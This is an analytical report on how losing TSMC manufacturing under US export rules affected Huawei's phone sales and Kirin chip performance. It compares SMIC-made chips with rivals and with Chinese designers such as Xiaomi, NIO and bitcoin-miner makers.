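Three other events could explain part of this decline, one of which is the loss of Google's services. After the 2019 listing, Google could not supply its apps for new Huawei phones, and European customers had little interest in a phone without Gmail, YouTube and Google's app store. Huawei's shipments outside China were already 27% lower in the second quarter of 2020 than a year earlier, before any chips stopped arriving. *Xiaomi enters top three for first time as smartphone market picks up* (Canalys, 2020) and Canalys' figures for China together imply a fall of about 31% outside China in the third quarter. The loss of Google's apps therefore probably caused much of the worldwide decline up to that point.

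Mainland China is a better place to look for the effect of the chip rules, because phones sold there do not come with Google's apps anyway. Third-quarter sales there give only weak evidence that the rules hurt Huawei. Canalys reported that Huawei had to restrict its phone shipments after the August rule, and its sales in China fell by 18%. But the whole Chinese market shrank by 15%, and sales also fell by 18% at Oppo, a rival that was not under sanctions. Huawei's market share fell by only about three percentage points from the previous quarter.

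In the fourth quarter of 2020, the first full quarter after TSMC's deliveries ended, Huawei's shipments in China fell by 44% from a year earlier, while the market fell by 4%. Its four largest rivals each grew by at least 20%, and Huawei's share dropped from 41% to 22% in three months. In Canalys' *China smartphone market declines 11% in 2020*, analyst Nicole Peng attributed the fall to supply, saying Huawei could not meet the "huge demand" for its phones. A loss of interest among buyers would have produced similar shipment figures, but a supply shortage fits the sudden timing better.

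The pandemic distorts both measures of Huawei's decline. Huawei took first place in the spring of 2020 largely because China recovered early while Samsung's main markets were in lockdown, and Canalys's Ben Stanton thought it would not have happened otherwise. Huawei's fall from first to sixth therefore overstates the damage, since its starting rank was unusually high. Comparing the first quarters of 2020 and 2021 understates it, because the lockdown had shrunk China's phone market by nearly 20% in early 2020 and Huawei's sales were already depressed.

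The sale of Honor also makes Huawei's 2021 decline look steeper than it was. Canalys' *China smartphone market Q1 2021* puts Honor's shipments in China at nearly 5 million. Adding them to Huawei's worldwide total gives about 23.6 million, a fall of 52% from a year earlier instead of 62%. Another research firm, Omdia, found a steeper decline. IEEE ComSoc's *Omdia and IDC* (2021) gives Omdia's counts as 14.7 million Huawei phones, about 70% fewer than a year earlier, and 3.6 million Honor phones. Even with Honor included, Huawei's phone shipments fell by at least half on either firm's count.

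Honor is also the closest thing to a control group for Huawei's loss of chips. It had Huawei's experience and many of its retail strengths in China, but it was not on the Entity List and could buy chips again. In the second quarter of 2021 it shipped 6.9 million phones in China, 40% more than in the previous quarter. Huawei fell out of the Chinese top five for the first time in over seven years, according to Canalys' *China smartphone market share Q221*, so it must have shipped fewer phones than the brand it had just sold. The two companies differed in other ways, including price range and political prominence, but access to chips is the most obvious reason one grew and the other shrank.

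Restrictions on design software cannot explain the fall in late 2020. Designing a phone processor takes years, so losing design software mostly affects later products. HiSilicon had already finished designing the Kirin 9000, and TSMC was producing it. Manufacturing limited Huawei's sales, at least in those months, because no foundry was allowed to make more of the chips and Chinese foundries were not capable of making them.

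### How long ten million chips last

Huawei built up stocks in the months before the deadline. It did not say how many Kirin 9000s it had received. Frumusanu reported speculation of 3 to 5 million, while a telecoms expert quoted in the Chinese newspaper Global Times in September 2020 put the figure at about 10 million, or half a year of shipments. Peter Richardson, another Counterpoint analyst, warned that the larger estimate assumed Huawei had all the other parts for that many phones. If memory chips ran out first, some of the processors would be useless.

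How long a stock lasts depends on its size and how fast the company uses it. The Global Times figures imply that Huawei would sell about 20 million of these flagship phones a year. It shipped about 240 million phones of all models in 2019.

| Stock of Kirin 9000s | At 20 million phones a year | At 240 million phones a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 million | 8 weeks | 5 days |
| 5 million | 13 weeks | 8 days |
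| 10 million | 26 weeks | 15 days |

The last column shows the scale of Huawei's business. It is not a realistic forecast, because most of those 240 million phones used cheaper processors, which Huawei also had in stock. Huawei shipped about 50 million phones in the two quarters after the deadline, including Honor phones in the first of those quarters. Even if it had 10 million Kirin 9000s and used them all, it must have found other processors for at least 40 million phones.

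Analysts at the time expected the stocks to last until the spring. Paul Triolo of the consultancy Eurasia Group told Fortune's Clay Chandler that Huawei would probably run out of advanced phone chips early in 2021, and cited an estimate that it could make only 50 million phones that year (reported by Chan). *A possible semiconductor shortage looms over Huawei's new smartphone launch* (Elegant, 2020) reports that Counterpoint expected the chips to run out in March or April 2021. These dates depended on how quickly Huawei chose to use its chips. It shipped fewer than 4 million phones from its top range, the Mate series, in the last quarter of 2020. At that rate, 10 million Kirin 9000s would have lasted more than seven months, and 5 million nearly four.

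Huawei kept at least some of its TSMC-made chips for much longer. In late 2023 it was selling a laptop, the Qingyun L540, with a Kirin 9006C processor. Some observers wondered whether SMIC had made the processor, which would have meant that China could make 5 nm chips. TechInsights took the chip apart and reported in *Huawei Qingyun L540 Laptop* that TSMC had made it with the same process as the Kirin 9000. The chip was packaged, or put in its protective case, in week 35 of 2020, which began on 24 August, three weeks before the deadline.

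The laptop went on sale more than three years after TSMC made its processor, so a new product's launch date can be a bad guide to what Chinese fabs could make that year. The delay also shows that a stock of chips can last almost indefinitely if a company sells few enough of the products that use them. But it is weak evidence of how large the stock originally was, because Huawei may have needed only a small number of chips for the laptop.

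### Network equipment and revenue

Huawei's other large business, telecommunications equipment, needed far fewer chips than phones did, so Triolo expected chip stocks for 5G base stations to last longer. Wang was more pessimistic and told Fortune that without TSMC, Huawei would "lose the 5G market very fast", because network operators want assurance that their supplier can maintain equipment for years.

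According to CSIS, Huawei saved its chips for network equipment and premium phones, and sold Honor and its business in servers with Intel's x86 processors, now called xFusion. Huawei sold these businesses partly because of the chip shortage, so some of the decline in its revenue that followed from selling them was an effect of the rules. But counting all of that revenue as lost would overstate the effect, because Honor continued to sell phones under its new owners.

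Huawei's worldwide revenue fell by 28.5% between 2020 and 2021, about half the percentage drop in its phone shipments in early 2021. This difference would be expected if network equipment held up better, although phones and base stations have very different prices and the sale of two businesses affected the total. The annual figures also don't show how suddenly the damage came. Caixin reports that Huawei sold more than 105 million phones in the first half of 2020, and TSMC's deliveries continued for more than two months after that, so most of 2020 falls in the study's "before" period.

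Huawei's phone sales had still not recovered by early 2023, when it told investors that it hoped to sell 30 million phones that year, 88% fewer than in 2019. Its network business used few chips, which had given the company time, but HiSilicon had been able to order so much from TSMC because of phones.

### Almost three years without a new Kirin

In September 2020, Triolo said that no Chinese company would rescue Huawei, because SMIC was two or three generations behind. His judgement held for almost three years, as Huawei released no new flagship Kirin chip between October 2020 and August 2023. On 29 August 2023, Huawei launched the Mate 60 Pro with the Kirin 9000S, which HiSilicon designed and SMIC made on N+2, its second-generation 7 nm process.

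By October 2026 Huawei had shipped over 100 million products with Kirin chips since 2023, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Announces 100 Million Shipments for Products With its Kirin Chips*. The figure comes from Huawei and does not separate phones from other products. If nearly all of the products came after the Mate 60 Pro, the average is about 32 million a year. This is not strictly comparable with Huawei's 240 million phones in 2019, which included Honor's and many with other companies' processors. Still, Huawei's volume had recovered somewhat but was far below its earlier level. The recovery was also slower than some expected. Analysts with contacts in Huawei's supply chain reported in 2023 that it planned to sell 60 million phones in 2024, most or all of them with SMIC-made processors. Those sales alone would have been more than half of the total Huawei later announced.

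Four separate delays determined how soon the loss hurt and how long it lasted:

| Delay | What it involves | Huawei's experience |
|---|---|---|
| Legal notice | Suppliers finish and deliver chips already in production | Four months for HiSilicon's chips, four weeks for bought-in ones |
| Stock | The company uses the chips it has stored | About half a year for flagship phones on the higher estimate, and three years for some laptops |
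| Redesign | Engineers adapt the chip to another foundry's rules | Start and finish dates unknown |
| Ramp-up | The new foundry gets its process working and raises yield and volume | Work on N+2 had begun by early 2020, and phones reached buyers in August 2023 |

Notice and stock postpone the shortage, while redesign and ramp-up determine when it ends. If *N* is the notice period, *S* the time the stock lasts and *T* the time from the rule to the first products from the new foundry, the length of the shortage is roughly

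*G* = *T* − *N* − *S*.

For Huawei's flagship phones, *T* was about 39 months, from May 2020 to August 2023. The notice period was 4 months. If Counterpoint was right that the stock would run out in March or April 2021, *S* was 6 or 7 months and the shortage lasted about 28 or 29. Rationing makes these figures less exact, because a company that sells fewer phones to save chips is already losing sales to the shortage. Huawei's losses began in the autumn of 2020, well before its chips ran out.

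HiSilicon could start laying out a chip while SMIC was still improving its process, so the redesign and the ramp-up could overlap. *T* therefore lies between the longer of the two times and their sum. Outsiders cannot see when HiSilicon finished the layout, so it is hard to say for certain whether the redesign or the ramp-up delayed the new Kirin.

The available evidence points to the foundry. HiSilicon had been designing 7 nm phone chips since 2018. SMIC was selling its first 7 nm chips by July 2022, and possibly a year earlier. These were cryptocurrency mining chips, which were simpler to make because they lacked the dense memory of a phone processor. CSIS judges that SMIC already had the equipment for more complex chips in 2021 and mainly needed more skill and experience in using it. However, American suppliers of EDA software had been unable to renew HiSilicon's licences or send it updates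 since 2020, which could have slowed the redesign.

Another company that lost its foundry might have to wait longer than 39 months. SMIC was developing N+2 before the May rule, and it could still buy much of the foreign equipment that a 7 nm process needs. Huawei also had enough money and other business to survive three years without a new flagship processor. A smaller designer with one product and a few months of stock could fail before a new foundry was ready.

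## Same designer, different factory: Huawei's phone chips compared

SMIC has made HiSilicon's new phone processors since 2023, so comparing them with the Kirin 9000 is close to comparing *Q*(C, C) with *Q*(C, B). But HiSilicon had three more years to improve its designs, which makes SMIC look better than it is. HiSilicon also replaced most of Arm's processor cores with its own, called TaiShan, which could have made the new chips better or worse.

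The table gives the top clock speed of each type of core in GHz. The figures for the 9000S come from Gizchina's *Kirin 9000S CPU-GPU Performance Breakdown* (2023) and the fan site Huawei Central. The figures for the newest chip come from Notebookcheck's *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro*.

| Chip | On sale | Process | Main core | Middle cores | Small cores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirin 9000 | October 2020 | TSMC 5 nm | Arm A77, 3.13 | Arm A77, 2.54 | Arm A55, 2.05 |
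| Kirin 9000S | August 2023 | SMIC N+2 | TaiShan, 2.62 | TaiShan, 2.15 | Arm A510, 1.53 |
| Kirin 9020 | Late 2024 | SMIC N+2 | TaiShan, 2.50 | TaiShan, – | TaiShan, 1.60 |
| Kirin 9030 Pro | Late 2025 | SMIC N+3 | TaiShan, 2.75 | TaiShan, 2.27 | TaiShan, 1.72 |

The main core's clock speed fell by 16% when HiSilicon moved to SMIC. Five years after the Kirin 9000, it was still 12% lower.

### The first phone chip from SMIC

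Geekerwan, a Chinese hardware reviewer, tested the Kirin 9000S within two weeks of its launch. According to Gizchina, its CPU was less efficient than those of the Kirin 9000 and the Snapdragon 865, Qualcomm's 2020 flagship, which TSMC made on a 7 nm process. SMIC's N+2 is also a 7 nm-class process, so its age can't easily explain why the 9000S was less efficient than the 865. Either the TaiShan cores were less efficient than Arm's A77, or SMIC's version of 7 nm was worse than TSMC's, or both. The 9000S did beat the Snapdragon 888, but Samsung made that chip on its weak 5 nm process.

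At full load, the phone's main board drew nearly 13 W, too much to sustain. The larger TaiShan cores can each run two program threads at once, a feature called hyperthreading. Turning it on raised performance by 21.8% and power use by 24.2%, which made the chip slightly less efficient.

HiSilicon also replaced Arm's graphics processor with its own, the Maleoon 910. Geekerwan found it about as fast and as efficient as the Snapdragon 888's, and a bit less efficient than the Kirin 9000's. Results varied between games. In one, the 9000S produced 52 frames per second at 7.0 W while the Kirin 9000 produced 54 at 5.8 W, so the 9000S delivered 20% fewer frames per joule. In another, it delivered 11% more frames per joule, with 58 frames per second at 7.0 W against the Kirin 9000's 56 at 7.5 W.

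Patel, Ahmad and Xie (2023), in *China AI & Semiconductors Rise*, were more enthusiastic. They called the chip "technically incredible" and its modem as good as Qualcomm's best, but they too judged its speed and power level with those of Qualcomm chips one to two years old. The Kirin 9000 had been competitive with the best Android chips of its own year. HiSilicon had therefore fallen about one to two years behind its rivals, even though it could work on its designs throughout.

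### The same Arm core from two foundries

HiSilicon's Kirin 9000S and Qualcomm's Snapdragon 8 Gen 1 both use Arm's A510 for their small cores, so comparing those cores nearly isolates the effect of the foundry. The Kirin was made on N+2 and the Snapdragon on Samsung's 4 nm process. Patel and colleagues found the two versions "effectively on par" in both performance and power, and Geekerwan rated the Kirin's slightly more efficient. Judging by the process names, Samsung's version should have been clearly better, and Patel and colleagues concluded that N+2 was better than most people in the West realised.

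They also attribute part of the result to Samsung's poor yield and SMIC's good yield. When low yield leaves a company with too few good chips, it can relax its test limits and sell some that it would otherwise reject, so the average chip in customers' phones gets worse. Patel and colleagues report that phones with the Snapdragon 8 Gen 1 differed from one another by more than 10% in the same conditions once they had warmed up.

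The evidence that SMIC's yield was good is weaker. It consisted of clean-looking images of the transistors, forum posts in which 9000S phones varied little, and remarks from sources in China, who put SMIC's defect density at about twice TSMC's. Fifteen months later, *Huawei's new Mate 70 phone shows its chip advances are stalling* (Savov and Wu, 2024) reported that SMIC was struggling with poor yield and reliability.

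Samsung's 4 nm process is also a weak benchmark. Qualcomm's chips became considerably more efficient when the company switched from it to TSMC's in 2022, so SMIC would still be well behind TSMC if it matched Samsung.

A small core at a low clock speed is also a poor test of a manufacturing process. Frumusanu compared Arm's A55 core in the Snapdragon 865, which TSMC made at 7 nm, and the Snapdragon 888, which Samsung made at 5 nm. Both ran at 1.8 GHz with the same amount of cache. On a program that mostly stays within the cache, they scored 6.81 and 6.84 and used almost the same power. The 888 used clearly more power than the 865 only in its faster middle cores, which ran at 2.42 GHz.

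Voltage explains most of this. The power a chip uses for switching is roughly

*P* ∝ *C* × *V*² × *f*,

where *C* is the electrical capacitance that the chip charges and discharges, *V* the voltage and *f* the clock frequency. Transistors need a higher voltage to switch faster, and on a weaker process the voltage has to rise sooner and further. The Kirin's A510 cores ran at only 1.5 GHz, so their good showing is not evidence of how N+2 performs at 2.5 or 3 GHz.

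Geekerwan's results for the larger cores were worse. The main TaiShan core was slower than the Snapdragon 888's X1 and used about 1 W more, and the middle cores were a little behind the Arm A710 cores in the Snapdragon 8 Gen 1. Arm's small core performed as well when made by SMIC as when made by Samsung, while Huawei's own cores did worse than Arm's. This suggests that TaiShan was the weaker design. But the larger cores also ran at higher clock speeds, where a weak process does the most harm, so SMIC's N+2 process alone could explain the pattern.

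### Two years on one process

TechInsights' *Huawei Matebook Contains Kirin X90, using SMIC 7nm (N+2) Technology* (2025) found that the Kirin X90 chip in a laptop Huawei launched in May 2025 was still made with N+2, although many had expected a new 5 nm-class process. So for nearly two years, any improvement in HiSilicon's chips had to come from better designs or from SMIC's growing experience with the same process.

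Huawei's first step up from the Kirin 9000S was the Kirin 9010, launched in its Pura 70 phones in 2024. *Huawei's new Kirin 9010 brings minor CPU improvements* reports that it beat the 9000S in Geekbench by only single-digit percentages. Sohail, writing for the news site Wccftech, reports that an independent tester measured one of the 9010's performance cores and found it 30% slower than the Cortex-X2 in Qualcomm's Snapdragon 8+ Gen 1 at the same power. It also used 50% more power than the A77 in Qualcomm's Snapdragon 870.

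PhoneArena's *Huawei's new Kirin 9010 SoC shows huge performance gap* attributes the 30% deficit to SMIC's lack of cutting-edge lithography machines. The test cannot establish that cause on its own, because the Snapdragon used a different core and was also made on TSMC's 4 nm process.

HiSilicon changed more in the Kirin 9020. The chip had a modified layout and was 15% larger than the previous year's. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei sticks to 7nm for latest processor as China's chip advancements stall* gives its area as 136.6 mm². Alexandra Noguera, a circuit analyst at TechInsights, told Savov and Wu that "the redesign and learning" would make it perform better than its predecessor. The main core's top clock speed was lower than in the 9000S, so any gain in that core's performance must have come from doing more work per clock cycle.

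Noguera also said the 9020 would be slower, use more power and have a lower yield than a 2019 design on TSMC's 7 nm EUV process. Huawei was the only customer for that process, so the comparison is with an earlier HiSilicon design. The claim is more convincing about the two processes than about the finished chips, because the 2019 chip used Arm's A76 core and the 9020's main core was probably well ahead of that, since a slightly updated version of it matches a much newer Arm design.

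### The Kirin 9030 Pro

SMIC's N+3 process reached the market in late 2025 in Huawei's Mate 80 phones. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) identified the process through a teardown of the phones' chip. N+3 packs transistors about as densely as TSMC's 6 nm process, an improved version of its 7 nm process. In June 2026, Ahmad and Wagner published the most detailed public study of the chip, combining their own teardown with benchmark results from several testers.

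The 9030 Pro has been described as a refresh of the 9020, with the same families of cores. The N+3 process made many of the chip's parts smaller, but its total area hardly changed because HiSilicon used the freed space to add more. The main core, excluding its private cache, shrank by 21%. HiSilicon doubled that cache to 2 MB, added a fourth middle core and raised the number of graphics units from four to six.

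The same pressure on space affected the NPU, which handles machine learning, over a longer period. The Kirin 9000 had two large NPU cores and one small one. HiSilicon dropped to one large and one small core on N+2, probably to save area, and added a second small core when N+3 made room. Here the foundry limited what the designers could fit on the chip, so the NPU had a missing core rather than a slower one.

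Some of the improvement came from design. The middle cores did 17% more integer work per clock than the 9020's, and the small cores 14% more. Shrinking a core doesn't change how much work it does per clock, so HiSilicon must have improved the cores or the caches around them. The small cores also became 45% more efficient on integer programs, while the middle cores became 7% less efficient. Neither type could hold its rated top speed in the tests, which Ahmad and Wagner took as a sign of limits on heat, power or stability.

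Graphics improved most. The new graphics processor was 70 to 79% faster than the 9020's in two 3DMark tests. It has 50% more units and 11% higher clock speeds, which together would account for a gain of about 67%, so most of the improvement came from fitting in more units. It was slightly ahead of the Snapdragon 8+ Gen 1 from 2022, but the newest Qualcomm and MediaTek flagships were still 2.4 to 3.2 times as fast.

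The 9030 Pro's extra cores partly make up for their slow speed. *韬定律表现如何！麒麟9050完整性能测试* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 快科技, reports that the chip scored 1,596 points on one core and 6,802 on all cores in Geekbench 7. Apple's A19 Pro scored 3,421 and 10,099, so it was 2.1 times as fast on one core but only 1.5 times as fast on all cores. The Huawei scores may be somewhat low because Geekbench 7 had not been adapted to Huawei's operating system, and this held back the clock speed of a newer Kirin chip in the same round of tests.

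Huawei's main core gave the worst result. Ahmad and Wagner found that Apple's low-power core, meant for light tasks, ran integer programs 20% faster than Huawei's main core and drew 1 W, compared with 4.5 W for Huawei's. Apple's core was therefore 5.4 times as efficient, measured by speed per watt.

That figure is correct but somewhat unfair to Huawei, because it compares a core at its most strained with one built for low power. If voltage has to rise in proportion to frequency, the power formula makes power grow with the cube of the clock speed. Slowing Huawei's core until it drew 1 W would then leave it with

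(1 / 4.5)^(1/3) ≈ 0.61

of its top speed. Apple's core would be about twice as fast at equal power (1.2 / 0.61 ≈ 2.0). The cube rule is an idealisation that fails at low speeds, where voltage can't fall much further, so the real gap is probably wider than that. Even a factor of two, against Apple's minor core, is a very large difference.

### Splitting the gap into clock speed and work per clock

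A core's speed is the work it does per clock multiplied by the number of clock cycles per second. Per clock, Ahmad and Wagner place Huawei's main core at roughly the level of Arm's Cortex-X2, a 2021 design. Apple's M1 core, from 2020, does 35% more per clock and is 57% faster overall at similar power. The difference in clock frequency must therefore be

1.57 / 1.35 ≈ 1.16,

or 16%. The two percentages multiply, so they can't simply be added up to 57%. Logarithms turn the multiplication into a sum:

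ln 1.57 = ln 1.35 + ln 1.16
0.45 ≈ 0.30 + 0.15

About two thirds of the gap to the M1 comes from work done per clock cycle and one third from frequency. The table shows the same calculation for two current cores.

| Compared with Huawei's main core | Overall speed | Work per clock | Clock frequency | Share of gap due to work per clock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple M1 | 1.57× | 1.35× | 1.16× | 67% |
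| Arm C1 Ultra | 2.0× | 1.45× | 1.38× | 54% |
| Apple M5 | 2.7× | 1.60× | 1.69× | 47% |

Against the newest cores, Huawei's deficit is split almost evenly between work per clock and frequency. Both factors depend on both the designer and the foundry, so the split does not show that design is responsible for about half of the deficit or more.

To do more per clock cycle, a core has to work on more instructions at the same time, and engineers call a core that does this "wide". A wide core needs extra arithmetic units, larger buffers for waiting instructions and bigger caches, all of which use transistors. Dense, cheap transistors make such a core affordable, and a company whose foundry process is less dense and more expensive has to give something up to make room for it.

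In 2020, for example, Arm offered two cores of the same generation, the A78 and the larger X1. In Frumusanu's integer tests, the Snapdragon 888's A78 cores were only 4.9% faster than A77s at the same clock speed, while its X1 was about 24% faster. That means the X1 did very roughly 18% more per clock than the A78, though differences in cache size make the comparison inexact. The X1 did more because Arm gave it more transistors, not because Arm was better at designing it.

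Clock frequency also depends on both design and manufacturing. The designer decides how much logic a signal passes through in one clock cycle and how far apart the parts sit, while the foundry determines how fast the transistors switch at a given voltage. Samsung's phone chips show how much transistor speed can change. According to Frumusanu, the middle cores of the Exynos 990, on Samsung's 7 nm process, needed 1.05 V to reach 2.5 GHz, while those of the Exynos 2100, on its 5 nm process, needed 0.862 V. Since switching power depends on the square of voltage, the voltage drop alone would cut it by about a third. Some of the voltage drop may be due to the 2100's newer core.

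Huawei's stacked Kirin 9050 Pro, launched in September 2026, makes the effects of design and manufacturing even harder to separate. According to 快科技, it used over 30% less CPU power than the 9030 Pro at the same frequency, without a new process generation and with little change to the cores.

### How much of the gap is the foundry's?

Ahmad and Wagner support both readings of these results. They describe the cores' per-clock performance, which matches that of older high-end cores, as "a genuine design achievement", and say that Huawei cannot match the transistor budget or voltages of leading processes. But they also give Huawei's core designs, which they describe as a few generations behind, as a separate reason for the chip's poor efficiency.

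Evidence from a server chip also suggests that the cores trail. Chips and Cheese, a site that studies processor design, tested the Kunpeng 920, which uses an earlier TaiShan core from before the cut-off. *Huawei's Kunpeng 920 and TaiShan v110 CPU Architecture* reports that each group of four cores could read only 21.7 GB/s from the shared cache, a tighter bottleneck than in Intel's comparable designs. The bottleneck comes mainly from how the designers connected the parts. But the Intel core in the comparison was much newer.

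A later server chip did better. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new CPU matches Zen 3 in single-core performance* reports a leaked Geekbench result that put the TaiShan V120, the core family used in the 9000S, roughly level with AMD's Zen 3 from late 2020. A single score is weak evidence because it mixes work per clock with clock speed, but the implied lag of about three years fits the phone results.

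Comparing today's gap with the gap in 2020, when TSMC still made HiSilicon's chips, is a better way to separate the two readings. Arm's best core in 2020 was the X1, which ran at 2.84 GHz in the Snapdragon 888. Its equivalent today is the C1 Ultra.

| Arm's best core relative to the Kirin's main core | Work per clock | Clock frequency | Overall speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snapdragon 888 and Kirin 9000 | 1.24× | 0.91× | 1.12× |
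| C1 Ultra and Kirin 9030 Pro | 1.45× | 1.38× | 2.0× |
| Growth of the gap | 1.17× | 1.52× | 1.78× |

Measured on a logarithmic scale, clock frequency accounts for nearly three quarters of the growth in the gap. The estimate is rough because it combines tests by different people using different software. It also makes the Kirin 9000 look slightly better than it should, because Samsung's poor process held back the Snapdragon 888. But if the Snapdragon's X1 core had run at 3.13 GHz, like the Kirin, frequency would still account for about two thirds.

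This points towards the foundry. HiSilicon's own core now does at least as much per clock as the X1, and about a quarter more than the core HiSilicon licensed for the Kirin 9000, yet its clock speed is 12% lower than the licensed core's. The Kirin 9000, which TSMC made in 2020, reached 3.13 GHz, and the M1, made on the same TSMC process, ran only slightly faster, at about 3.2 GHz by the calculation above. HiSilicon is unlikely to have lost the ability to lay out a fast core since then, although TaiShan is a different design from the A77 and may be harder to run at high speed.

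More than half of Huawei's present speed gap to Apple, measured on a logarithmic scale, already existed when both companies were using TSMC's 5 nm process, so losing TSMC cannot have caused that part. If Huawei's current core does at least 24% more work per clock cycle than the A77, which was the Kirin 9000's main core, and Apple's M1 does 35% more than Huawei's current core, then the M1 does at least 67% more than the A77. The M1's clock speed was also slightly higher, so it was about 1.7 times as fast as the Kirin 9000's main core. Apple's M5 is 2.7 times as fast as the 9030 Pro's.

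The claim that manufacturing explains the lag is therefore better supported when Huawei is compared with its Android rivals than with Apple. HiSilicon was nearly level with those rivals in 2020, and most of the gap that has opened since is in clock speed, which a weak manufacturing process harms most. Its cores also trail the best designs, and a new contract with TSMC would not fix that immediately. But a phone-chip company doesn't need to design the best cores if it can license them, as HiSilicon did for the Kirin 9000.

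## Other Chinese designers, with and without foreign foundries

If manufacturing holds China back more than design does, other Chinese designers should come close to the frontier when a foreign foundry makes their chips and struggle when they lose that foundry. Xiaomi and several carmakers kept their access to foreign foundries for years after Huawei was cut off, but Phytium, Biren and Moore Threads did not.

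### Xiaomi's phone processors

Xiaomi, the world's third-largest phone maker, launched a high-end processor called the XRING O1 in May 2025. TechInsights' *Xiaomi Xring 01 SoC Floorplan Analysis* (2025) identifies its process as N3E, TSMC's second-generation 3 nm technology. Apple had introduced its M4 on N3E a year earlier, and Qualcomm's Snapdragon 8 Elite had followed in October 2024.

Xiaomi licensed most of the computing parts of its chip. Raphael writes in *Xiaomi’s New Self-Developed Silicon Powered by Arm Marks a 15-year Alliance Milestone* that Arm supplied the CPU cores, the graphics processor and the interconnect. He credits Xiaomi with the "back-end and system-level design", meaning the physical layout and the way the parts work together. Raphael works for Arm, so his praise for a customer is weak evidence, but he had no reason to understate Arm's share.

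Notebookcheck's *Xiaomi XRing O1 review sneak peek* compares two Xiaomi phones, one with the O1 and one with the Snapdragon 8 Elite. In Geekbench 6, the O1 scored 2,985 points on one core and 9,250 on all cores, against 3,089 and 9,404 for the Snapdragon. The O1 uses cores designed by Arm, while Qualcomm designed the Snapdragon's cores itself, so Arm deserves as much credit as Xiaomi for the close scores.

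Xiaomi's next chip, the XRING O3, came out in August 2026. HotHardware reports that TSMC makes it on N3P, a later version of 3 nm, and that it has 24 billion transistors on 133 mm². Apple and MediaTek had sold N3P chips since September 2025, so Xiaomi was again about a year behind the first products made on the same process. Its rivals were about to move to 2 nm.

Comparing Xiaomi's chip with MediaTek's Dimensity 9500 isolates Xiaomi's own work better, because both use the same types of Arm core and the same TSMC process. King of Computer Media's *Geekerwan’s In-Depth Test of Xiaomi’s XRING O3* (2026) reports that Xiaomi's version of the largest core, the C1 Ultra, was smaller and much more efficient than MediaTek's. Xiaomi's smallest cores matched the peak speed of MediaTek's on half the power. Geekerwan attributed the difference to physical design, where Xiaomi had added more than 2,400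 custom cells to TSMC's standard ones.

Nobody could make this comparison for the Kirin 9000. MediaTek has long experience with TSMC, so Xiaomi's lead is strong evidence that a Chinese team can do excellent physical design when it has a leading foundry's process kit. The test was imperfect because Geekerwan used a development board instead of a phone, and Xiaomi gave its chip larger caches and had almost a year longer to work with N3P.

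A finished tablet gave similar results to the prototype. Notebookcheck's *Xring O3 outperforms the Snapdragon 8 Elite Gen 5* (2026) cites tests in which the O3 roughly matched the Snapdragon and Apple's A19 Pro in single-core performance and beat both in multi-core performance. In a demanding graphics test, the O3 scored 4,658 and the Snapdragon 3,163.

Some of this lead came from using more silicon. The O3 has ten CPU cores, while the Snapdragon has eight and the A19 Pro six. It is also larger than the Snapdragon even though, unlike the Kirin 9000, it has no modem. With all ten cores busy, the O3 drew 20 W, which is normal for a thin laptop but far too much for a phone to sustain.

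The O3 can also be compared with Huawei's Kirin 9030 Pro, which is similar in size. The table gives Geekbench 7 scores. The O3 scores are averages from Notebookcheck's *Xiaomi Xring O3*, and the others are from 快科技.

| Chip | Process | One core | All cores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple A19 Pro | TSMC N3P | 3,421 | 10,099 |
| Xiaomi XRING O3 | TSMC N3P | 2,801 | 10,750 |
| Huawei Kirin 9030 Pro | SMIC N+3 | 1,596 | 6,802 |

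Xiaomi's chip is about 1.76 times as fast as Huawei's on one core. Its rated clock speed is 4.35 GHz, 1.58 times Huawei's 2.75 GHz. If both chips held those speeds, clock speed explains about four fifths of the performance gap on a logarithmic scale. Ahmad and Wagner's tests of the same Arm core suggest a share closer to half, so the true share is uncertain.

Huawei's HiSilicon had been designing flagship phone chips for years before Xiaomi made the O1, yet the O1 is much faster than HiSilicon's current chip. This favours the manufacturing explanation, but Xiaomi also used Arm's newest cores while Huawei used its own, so the speed gap reflects both a better foundry and a better licensed core.

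Xiaomi has not shown that it can do this at scale. AsiaOne's *Xiaomi launches new Xring chip, partners with TSMC for production, sources say* (2026) reports sales of about 150,000 phones with the O1 in the chip's first 15 months, although Xiaomi counts over a million devices including tablets and watches. Xiaomi's target for the folding phone with the O3 was 200,000 to 300,000 units. The company sold 65 million phones in the first half of 2026, nearly all of them with other companies' processors.

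### Chips for driver assistance

Chinese carmakers have also begun designing chips. NIO presented its Shenji NX9031, a 5 nm chip for driver assistance, in September 2023. *Nio and Xpeng’s in-house chips enter tapeout phase, paving way for deployment*, from KrASIA, reports that the chip has more than 50 billion transistors, over three times as many as the Kirin 9000. The NX9031 reached customers in early 2025, more than four years after Apple's first 5 nm chip.

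NIO was much closer to the leading edge among car chips. In July 2024, TechNode (2024) named only a few companies, such as Qualcomm and Ambarella, that had announced 5 nm production, and Tesla was reportedly planning a chip at 4 or 5 nm. Car chips usually adopt new processes later than phone chips, because they must survive years of heat and vibration and because carmakers buy fewer of them.

NIO licensed part of its chip's design. According to Evertiq, the chip has 32 general-purpose Arm cores, a neural processor and a graphics processor. Most of its published speed figures come from NIO, and driving chips run their makers' own software, so outsiders cannot rank these chips the way they rank phone chips.

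Sales are better evidence that the chips work. Gasgoo's *From Price Shocks to Self-Reliance* (2026) reports that NIO had delivered more than 250,000 Shenji chips by July 2026. BYD had begun mass production of a 4 nm chip, and Li Auto had introduced one at 5 nm. XPeng had won a contract to supply its Turing chip to Volkswagen, which could have bought from Nvidia or Qualcomm, whereas HiSilicon had sold mostly to its parent company.

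*芯片管制收紧， 汽车智驾可能成为第一批受害者* (李, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet LatePost, reports that every newer Chinese carmaker except Huawei that had its own driving chips depended on foreign manufacturing by TSMC or Samsung.

### Bitcoin miners on new processes

Chinese designers of bitcoin-mining chips have sometimes used a new process before any Western company. In 2023, TechInsights found a chip made on Samsung's first 3 nm process in the Whatsminer M56S++, a mining machine from the Chinese company MicroBT. This was the first known commercial product to use that process's new type of transistor.

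This kind of early access requires much less design skill for a mining chip than for a phone processor. A mining chip repeats one calculation, so its designers draw a small circuit, optimise it heavily and copy it many times. It needs no licensed processor core as complex as Arm's, no modem and little memory. If a defect ruins one copy, the others can keep working. Foundries like such customers because a small, repetitive chip gives them usable output while yield is still low.

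Mining chips therefore show that Chinese teams can work with unfinished design rules and reduce a layout's power consumption, but they are poor evidence about processor architecture. SMIC's first 7 nm products were also mining chips, so the same caution applies to them.

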